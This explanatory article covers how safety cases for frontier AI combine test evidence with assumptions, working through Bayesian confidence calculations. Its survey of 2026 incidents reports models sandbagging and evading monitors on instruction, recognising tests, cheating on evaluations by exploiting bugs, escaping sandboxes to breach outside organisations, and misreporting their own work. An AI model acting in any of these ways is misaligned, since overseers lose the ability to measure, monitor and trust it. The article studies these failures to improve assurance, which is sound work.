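# How safety cases should combine evidence and assumptions about AI systems

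## What is a safety case, and where do assumptions enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to license a reactor or release software. A reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and the case goes to whoever makes the decision. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

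Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in the years after the Windscale accident of 1957, according to Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), and the law required them from 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but this does not show that safety cases caused the fall. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. In defence, the British military's Standard 00-56 contains a much-cited definition of a safety case, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 warned that safety cases can easily turn into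 paperwork. Civil aviation instead uses software guidelines, DO-178C, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for them. A manufacturer who prefers another method may justify it with an assurance case, which is the same kind of argument applied to any important property, including safety.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out what such a document might contain. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and object that the AI researchers adopted the name but omitted much of the method. Safety engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly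 argue, from tests on a finished model, that it is safe to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan give the example of an aeroplane, which is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, where testing was one step among many. A case that relies almost entirely on tests also assumes whatever must be true for those tests to be informative.

### The parts of a safety case, in one example

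*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an argument of this kind for hacking. Its top claim, the conclusion the whole case must establish, is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is supported by subclaims, which are premises offered directly for a higher claim. The argument first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, then divides the conventional ones by attacker, means and target. One resulting subclaim, slightly simplified, is that **the model cannot materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack**. The case is therefore an "inability argument", meaning that it rests on what the model cannot do even with no safeguards in place.

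Evaluators can't test that subclaim by giving the model to criminals, so they give it "capture the flag" exercises instead. These are hacking puzzles in which the solver has to extract a hidden string of characters from a target system. Some of the puzzles test finding weaknesses and others test exploiting them. The evaluators also estimate how well a novice, and someone one skill level above a novice, would do with only internet search, and they use those estimates to set a pass mark. If the model scores below the mark on both sets of puzzles, those results are the evidence for the subclaim.

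In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe two of the reasoning steps that connect the evidence to the subclaim. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and checking safety cases. The first step states only what somebody measured, which is that the model scored below the mark when run in a certain way on certain puzzles. The second step concludes from this that the model cannot materially help a novice. If the records are in order, there is little to dispute in the first step. Almost all the doubt is in the second, because it infers a claim about the world from a claim about puzzles.

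That swap needs auxiliary assumptions, premises that must hold for the evidence to bear on the claim although the evidence does not measure them. Three matter most here:

- **Elicitation was adequate.** Elicitation is the effort that evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do. They try many prompts, give the model a web browser and other tools, wrap it in software that lets it work through long tasks, and train it further on similar problems. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with this help.
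- **The tasks resemble real misuse.** A model could do badly at puzzles and still supply the one thing that a real novice lacked.
- **The model did not underperform on purpose.** Researchers call such underperformance sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues judged the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it, a judgement that needs checking again for each new generation.

The test results alone do not entail the claim. To show this it is enough to describe one situation in which the results are exactly as recorded and the claim is false, and each assumption supplies one. The evaluators stopped at simple prompts and an attacker did not. Or the puzzles called for skills that the real attack does not require. Or the model recognised the test and held back. Write $F$ for "the model failed the tests", $C$ for the claim, and $A_1, A_2, A_3$ for the assumptions. The inference from $F$ to $C$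 is invalid. What the case needs is

$$(F \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3) \Rightarrow C,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Even this holds only if "adequate" means something strong, roughly that no relevant attacker would get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues also need the pass mark to be in the right place, and they need poor elicitation and sandbagging to be the only important ways in which a test can understate a model's ability. They leave that last premise as a bare assumption with no evidence under it.

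### Sideclaims

Assurance 2.0 puts premises of this sort in sideclaims. Each step of the argument may carry a sideclaim, which explicitly states the conditions under which that step is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give an example from their own extension of the cyber case. The claim is that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. All three could be true and the main claim still false, because time might pass between one stage and the next. The sideclaim therefore states that the stages follow one another without delay.

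A second sideclaim in the same example is that the developer's rehearsals of the emergency protocol represent real conditions. A reviewer with grounds to think that staff would ignore the protocol under pressure has a defeater. This is a reason that, if true, would break a step of the argument or make its claim false. Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim directly, defeaters that cast doubt on the quality of the evidence, and defeaters that show that good evidence doesn't support the claim. A false auxiliary assumption often leads to the third kind, because the test logs can be flawless and still have no bearing on what a novice could do.

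In logic, a sideclaim is another premise. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, "if the sideclaim holds, then the subclaims imply the parent claim" is equivalent to "the sideclaim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim". Their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), describes the distinction between sideclaims and subclaims as "methodological rather than logical". They keep it because most of the remaining doubt is often about the conditions on a step, and a separate slot requires somebody to write those conditions down and examine them. Their earlier report gives a related reason. When premises merely suggest a conclusion, there is some unnamed doubt about whether the conclusion follows, and an author who has to state a sideclaim has to name that doubt.

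In 2015, Rushby asked whether assumptions deserve separate treatment. One reason they might is that other premises may make no sense without them, as "$x/y > 3$" means nothing when $y$ is zero. But a claim needs all its premises to be true, whatever their label, so he found little difference. As a compromise, he proposed reading each premise as if the premises listed before it were true. Buhl and colleagues instead put assumptions in the statement of scope at the front of the document. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and once progress has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Such a condition limits the whole case, while a sideclaim shows which inference fails if the condition is not met. Most of the argument in the cyber example depends on sideclaims, although the name can make them sound minor.

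### Conditional probability, Bayes' rule and independence

Goemans and colleagues admit that they treat a claim as fully true once it is substantiated. They suggest attaching probabilities to claims instead. An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it being true, and her doubt is one minus that probability.

In an example with invented figures, 1,000 models look to the assessor, before any testing, just like the one she is assessing. The claim is true for 600 of them, meaning they cannot help a novice, and false for the other 400. Of the 600 that cannot help, 570 fail the tests, as do 80 of the 400 that can.

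The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$, written $P(A \mid B)$, is the share of the $B$ cases in which $A$ also holds:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

So $P(F \mid C) = 570/600 = 0.95$: an unable model fails 95 per cent of the time. The assessor wants the reverse, the probability that the model is unable given that it failed. Altogether 650 models fail and 570 of them are unable, which gives $570/650$, or about 0.88. Bayes' rule is this count written as a formula, with $\neg C$ for "the claim is false":

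$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F \mid C)\,P(C) + P(F \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.6}{0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.88.$$

Conditioning on $F$ means exactly this: taking $F$ as given and recomputing the other probabilities.

The auxiliary assumptions enter the formula through $P(F \mid \neg C)$, the chance that a capable model fails the test anyway. Good elicitation, realistic tasks and honest effort keep it low. Suppose elicitation was poor and 280 of the 400 capable models fail instead of 80. The same test result then supports a confidence of only $570/850$, about 0.67. If capable models failed as often as incapable ones, confidence would stay at the 0.60 it had before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise assessors to consider how much the evidence changes their confidence as well as the final figure, since a high final figure may come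 from a high starting one. Here confidence rises by 28 percentage points with sound tests and by 7 with poor elicitation.

The probability that two statements both hold is $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A \mid B) \times P(B)$. If learning $B$ doesn't change the probability of $A$, the two are independent and the rule reduces to $P(A) \times P(B)$. Bloomfield and Rushby use this rule to combine a subclaim with its sideclaim. With 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.9 for the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 for the strength of the inference, confidence in the parent claim is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.684$. They expect the subclaim and sideclaim to be independent in most cases. When they aren't, the assessor has to estimate the conditional probability directly, which is a numerical version of Rushby's reading of premises in order. If knowing that the sideclaim holds would raise her confidence in the subclaim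 from 0.8 to 0.85, the product of the first two factors is 0.765 instead of 0.72.

A weaker kind of independence, called conditional independence, comes up whenever there are two pieces of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 models attempt a second set of puzzles with the original failure rates, 95 per cent for unable models and 20 per cent for able ones, and chance alone decides which models of each kind fail. Then 65 per cent of all the models fail the second set, but about 86 per cent of those that failed the first set do. The two results are not independent, because failing the first set is a sign that a model is unable. But once the assessor knows whether the model is able, she can learn nothing more about the second result from the first, so the results are conditionally independent given that fact. A shared fault removes even conditional independence, because if weak elicitation hid an able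 model's skill on the first set, it will probably hide it on the second.

### Confidence, system reliability and method reliability

Some safety claims include a probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes a claim about a system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when called upon, and then states how confident he is in that claim. He might be 90 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The "once in 1,000" describes the system's reliability, which is how often it works without failure under stated conditions, while the "90 per cent" describes the expert's state of knowledge. A month of further testing could raise his confidence to 95 per cent without changing the system.

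A safety case needs to state both the level of risk it claims and the confidence in that claim, or at least make clear which one it is giving. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a case as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim at a particular level of confidence. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This definition specifies the claim but not how confident anyone is that the system meets it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a very strong claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more.

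Method reliability is how often an assessment method gives correct verdicts over a stated range of cases. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence by analogy with a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, so she can say she is 95 per cent confident of sun tomorrow. The analogy distinguishes the forecast from the confidence in it, but it takes that confidence directly from her track record, which is method reliability. They state the condition for doing this, which is that the record is a guide to future forecasts, but that condition can fail for a particular day. For example, she may have forecast sun 200 times and been wrong 10 times, with 8 of those errors on the 40 days when a front was approaching. She was right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 80 per cent of the time on those 40 days. If a front is approaching today, 80 per cent is the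 better figure. The set of cases used to calculate reliability is called the reference class, and choosing it is an assumption.

The hacking tests can be right about most models and still leave an assessor close to even odds about a particular model that fails them. With the original figures, they were right about 890 of the 1,000 models, since 570 unable models failed and 320 able ones passed. In a more capable generation, where only 200 models in 1,000 are unable to help a novice, the same error rates would still make the tests right about 830. But 350 models would fail, and only 190 of those would be unable to help a novice, so confidence in the claim after a failed test would be 54 per cent. An assessor who used the tests' overall accuracy of 83 per cent as her confidence would be 29 points too high.

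## Which assumptions do AI safety cases rest on, and how have they held up?

The cyber example assumed adequate elicitation, honest effort and realistic tasks. Arguments about 2026 models need at least four more assumptions, and the table lists all seven. "Failed" means somebody relied on the assumption and it turned out to be false. "Untested" means nobody has reported an observation that could have counted against the assumption.

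| Assumption | What it allows a safety case to conclude | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate elicitation | No attacker would get much more out of the model than the evaluators did | Mostly untested |
| Honest performance | Low scores mean low ability, and good conduct in a test means good conduct elsewhere | Failed in part for conduct; for ability, models can underperform unnoticed on instruction, but whether they do so unprompted is untested |
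| Resemblance to use | Results in tests carry over to deployment | Failed in several measured cases |
| Correct scoring | A score reflects what the model solved | Failed on two prominent measures |
| Isolation | The test harms nobody outside, and the model had no outside help | Failed at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Readable reasoning | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would notice a harmful plan | Failed in some adversarial tests; weakening |
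| Continuity | Findings about an earlier model apply to its successor | Mixed |

### Elicitation and honest performance

There is little direct evidence about the evaluators' effort. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own software. This kind of access removes some of the ways a test can understate a model's abilities. METR does not estimate how much ability its tests might still have missed.

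Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a bigger worry than it was in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues could largely discount it. OpenAI can't discount it for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it underperformed on purpose and the monitors did not notice. Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI does not report that it sandbags of its own accord. Still, developers can no longer argue that models are incapable of sandbagging, so they need another reason to believe that a particular model didn't do it.

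A related problem for behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, published a study of "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that special training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test. The two organisations also saw evaluation awareness rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

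Anthropic researchers looked for the same effect inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training. Some of these patterns were associated with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed patterns associated with such content, the model mentioned the test much less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Suppressing an internal pattern can disturb a model in other ways, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole increase in misbehavior.

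*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that models behaved less safely in a test than in real use, the opposite of what the preceding point would suggest. The study tested whether six OpenAI models heeded warnings they encountered during a task, and compared the results with comparable situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

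A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to explain much of this. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real uses. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent. The wrong guess gives a model a reason to ignore the warning, which may look like a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation by changing what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right or the wrong objective shifted success substantially in opposite directions.

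Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and matched the test to real use only approximately. Still, assessors can no longer allow for evaluation awareness just by discounting every good result, because the error can go either way, depending on a guess the model makes.

Newer models may also respond differently to being told they are in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to elicit one. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Because the line mentions behaviour, it may have hinted at the objective, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result. Peralice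 calls the finding very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task that was not designed as a trap, so its low rate on deliberate traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

A test can miss important failures even when the model is unaware of being tested. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 involving a model trained for long-running tasks. The model had gone through the usual checks and was in limited use inside the company when staff saw "novel failures" that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and restored access on a limited basis. The old tests may have measured what they were designed to measure, but the assumption that they covered the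 important ways to fail was false.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes conversations with an earlier model, removes information that identifies the user, keeps the opening of each conversation and simulates how the new model would continue it. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. Monitors raised about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol.

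The simulation gives better evidence than a set of invented puzzles, but it assumes that the model will take made-up tool replies for real ones. A capable model can notice when those replies don't fit together. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that this may change how the model behaves even when the conversation is real, and that an environment that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer therefore can't establish once and for all that a test is realistic.

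As OpenAI points out, user conversations are private, so evaluators outside the company generally can't see the records needed to check whether a test predicts a model's behavior in use. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison because they had Codex logs.

### Correct scoring

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers long used to compare models. Hidden tests decide whether each solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier, because some of those tests were flawed and some of the problems had leaked into training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

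The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the whole set. At least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the full benchmark. OpenAI audited problems that were likely to be faulty, so the result does not give an error rate for the rest.

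Leaked problems inflate a model's score, and tests that reject correct answers lower it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Rejected answers are the dangerous fault for an inability argument, because they can keep a capable model below the pass mark.

METR ran into a harder version of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

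| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row depends on a different auxiliary assumption. Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved it honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. If the task is counted as a success, the assumption is that the exploit is the skill being measured. Discarding the attempts is harmless only if the tasks on which Sol cheated were otherwise like the rest, and they weren't, since METR was left with no data on several informative long tasks.

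Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has decided how to score cheating, and that decision alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. An assessor who took the first row at face value would leave out the largest source of error. METR declined to treat any of the numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

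### Isolation of the test environment

Evaluators usually test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to outside systems. A safety case relies on this isolation to claim both that the testing is harmless and that the score is valid, since a model that can reach outside systems may find help or answers there.

Two of OpenAI's assumptions about agents under test failed in July 2026. Hundreds of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not get out. It had also assumed that they could not communicate with one another, but METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had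 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The evaluators had believed that the tests were closed off, but a configuration error made that false for months before the disclosure. The state of California now alleges in a lawsuit that there were 80 incidents of lost control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but this is one party's claim in a dispute.

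OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model in training still reached the live internet on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

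Monitoring did detect the September breach. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September detection because the engineers knew about the July incident when they built the system, but September is only a single live case.

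Many AI safety researchers blame what went wrong on a failure of alignment, while security practitioners mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. *AI as Normal Technology* takes a middle position, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. For a safety case, this disagreement matters mainly because it affects how to repair the isolation premise. If the practitioners are right, a proper inspection could justify the premise again. If they are wrong, the inspection has to include attacks by models at least as capable as those the sandbox must hold. OpenAI now runs such attacks continuously.

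### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan. If the chain of thought shows what drives the model's actions, a long record without such signs is evidence of safety. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases. Monitorability can also come from a model's actions or internal activity, but so far OpenAI has relied on the chain of thought as well.

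An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which the company took as support for this kind of monitoring. By September, however, it had reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Besides sandbagging undetected, Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card, the document on testing that accompanies a model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

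OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade its monitors. It has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also finds that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. These claims may be right, but the last one depends partly on what monitors can detect, and a model that is harder to monitor would also produce fewer flags.

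METR had raised a similar difficulty in June. It took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that catches overt cheating and concealment would probably catch something worse. But if future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Few flags could then indicate either good behavior or hidden misbehavior, and METR thinks that ordinary pre-deployment tests cannot determine which.

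OpenAI also does not expect the assumption to become more reliable by itself. Pachocki and colleagues studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, which leaves a monitor nothing to read, and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction during pretraining improves a model's unwritten reasoning, as do some design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. They acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect, but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up.

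A decline would also affect the awareness figures above, because they count only what models write about being in a test. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may have stopped noticing them or merely stopped writing about them.

### Continuity between models

Assessors usually build on earlier findings. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks. It did so on the condition that nothing critical to risk had changed in what the model could access, how its designers had built it or what its training rewarded. Listing these conditions explicitly lets reviewers check them.

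Without such conditions, the assumption that a new model will behave like its predecessor is fragile. For example, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission. The blogger thezvi reports this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, drawing on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. No harm followed, because OpenAI tested the new model instead of relying on the assumption.

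### What developers now offer as safety arguments

In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

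They do address most of the assumptions in the table. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress;
- review training data and adjust the automatic graders so that models gain nothing by exploiting them;
- attack their own sandboxes with models taken from frontier training runs;
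- keep chains of thought hidden from the graders, so that training doesn't teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

The guidelines are mostly instructions about what to do. A safety case also needs to state what can be concluded if they have been followed, and with how much confidence. For example, a threshold for evaluation awareness implies that results below it are trustworthy enough, and that claim needs its own argument. Neither The Indian Express nor thezvi reports any figure for confidence in the guidelines. The guidelines include a heading on the completeness of residual risks, but thezvi worries about relying on a list of risks at all, and doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

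By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is more open than most such documents about which assumptions the company won't rely on. It says that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. This protects less if the layers are likely to fail together, and OpenAI gives no probability for that.

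In 2024, Anthropic started from stricter assumptions when it sketched safety cases for a hypothetical, more dangerous model. It assumed that the developers could not rule out that the model was able to cause a catastrophe, or that it was able to sandbag tests and undermine monitoring. A safety case built on these assumptions has to rest on something other than the model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic stated the assumptions explicitly, but they describe an imagined model, and it did not assign them probabilities.

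The closest thing to a list of premises that outsiders can test comes from the work Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that a team of six will spend four months assessing: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong evaluations don't elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The evidence for the second and third claims depends on the fourth. If the reasoning were undetectable, a model that concealed it could pass the evaluations, and a clean record of internal use would show only that nobody had noticed an attempt. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to drop a finding because it is unfavourable.

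## When does relying on a favourable fact make a system look safer than it is?

An assessor who doubts an assumption can still work out how safe the system would be if the assumption were true. That figure is useful, but it usually overstates her confidence that the system is safe. The error grows the more she doubts the assumption and the more safety depends on it.

### Four probabilities that are easily confused

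Let $S$ be "the system is safe" and $A$ an auxiliary assumption, for example that elicitation was adequate. Suppose the assessor has read the test results and puts $P(A)$ at 0.8. If $A$ is true she is 99 per cent confident in $S$, and if $A$ is false she is only 50 per cent confident. In terms of 1,000 systems that all look to her like the one she is assessing, these invented figures mean:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
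|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true | 792 | 8 | 800 |
| Assumption false | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

She can read four different probabilities off this table, and someone in a hurried meeting could take any of them to mean "how sure we are that it's safe".

| Quantity | Value | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| $P(S \wedge A)$ | 0.792 | The assumption holds and the system is safe |
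| $P(S)$ | 0.892 | The system is safe |
| $P(S \mid A)$ | 0.99 | The system is safe, supposing that the assumption holds |
| $P(\neg A \vee S)$ | 0.992 | Either the assumption is false or the system is safe |

Only $P(S)$ is confidence in safety. The law of total probability gives it by splitting the cases according to whether $A$ holds and weighting each part by its probability:

$$P(S) = P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A) = 0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.892.$$

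A developer who reports 0.99 is stating a doubt of 1 per cent. The real doubt is 10.8 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the 200 systems for which the assumption is false. Rearranging the formula shows how big the overstatement is in general:

$$P(S \mid A) - P(S) = P(\neg A)\,\big[P(S \mid A) - P(S \mid \neg A)\big].$$

Here the overstatement is $0.2 \times 0.49$, or 9.8 percentage points. If poor elicitation hardly mattered, so that $P(S \mid \neg A)$ were 0.97, the overstatement would be 0.4 points, too small to matter. If the assessor were instead 99 per cent sure of $A$, it would be about half a point, but the stated doubt about $S$, 1 per cent, would still be a third too low.

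If $A$ makes safety less likely, the bracket is negative and relying on $A$ makes the system look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic deliberately did something like this when it based its 2024 sketches on pessimistic assumptions.

The last figure in the table, 0.992, is the probability of the statement "if the assumption holds, the system is safe", with "if" used as in formal logic. This statement is false only when the assumption holds and the system is unsafe, so it is true whenever the assumption is false. If an assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and the system is only 50 per cent likely to be safe even when it is true, the probability of the "if" statement is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 0.95. An expert could honestly be 95 per cent confident in the statement even though the safety case was worthless. A reviewer who hears that figure should ask whether it is the probability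 of the whole "if" statement or the probability of safety given that $A$ holds, which here is 0.5.

Doubt about whether a test result carries over to deployment arises in real safety arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an inability argument by Google DeepMind that used proxy tasks, which stand in for the abilities of interest. The results only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment. An assessor who assumed that the proxies were good would have missed how weak this evidence was.

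A safety case can't account for doubt about an assumption that nobody has written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks because the developer acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but doesn't spell them out in its framework. For automated monitoring, the review suggests assumptions such as that the chain of thought is faithful and that the monitor and the model do not collude.

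### What if nobody knows how safe the system is without the assumption?

$P(S \mid \neg A)$ is usually the hardest of the three inputs to estimate, because a safety case rarely contains any argument about what happens when $A$ is false. An assessor with no estimate of it can still calculate limits on $P(S)$ by setting it to 0 and then to 1. If all 200 systems with a false assumption are unsafe, $P(S)$ is 0.792. If all 200 are safe, it is 0.992. So $P(S \wedge A)$ and $P(\neg A \vee S)$, which were both wrong as statements of confidence, are correct as lower and upper limits on it. They differ by 0.2, which is the probability that $A$ is false.

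The developer's 0.99 is near the top of this range. But $P(S)$ equals 0.99 only if the system is just as safe when the assumption is false as when it is true, in which case the argument did not need the assumption.

Assurance 2.0 multiplies confidence in a reasoning step by confidence in its sideclaim. With $A$ as the sideclaim, the result is $0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792$, the lower end of the range. This is the probability that the argument succeeds, with its condition met and its claim true. It is a cautious estimate of safety because it leaves out cases where the system is safe even though the argument for it failed. A regulator may well want that caution, but she should check that the 0.99 is confidence given $A$. If somebody has already allowed for doubt about elicitation and enters 0.892 instead, the product is 0.714, which counts the same doubt twice.

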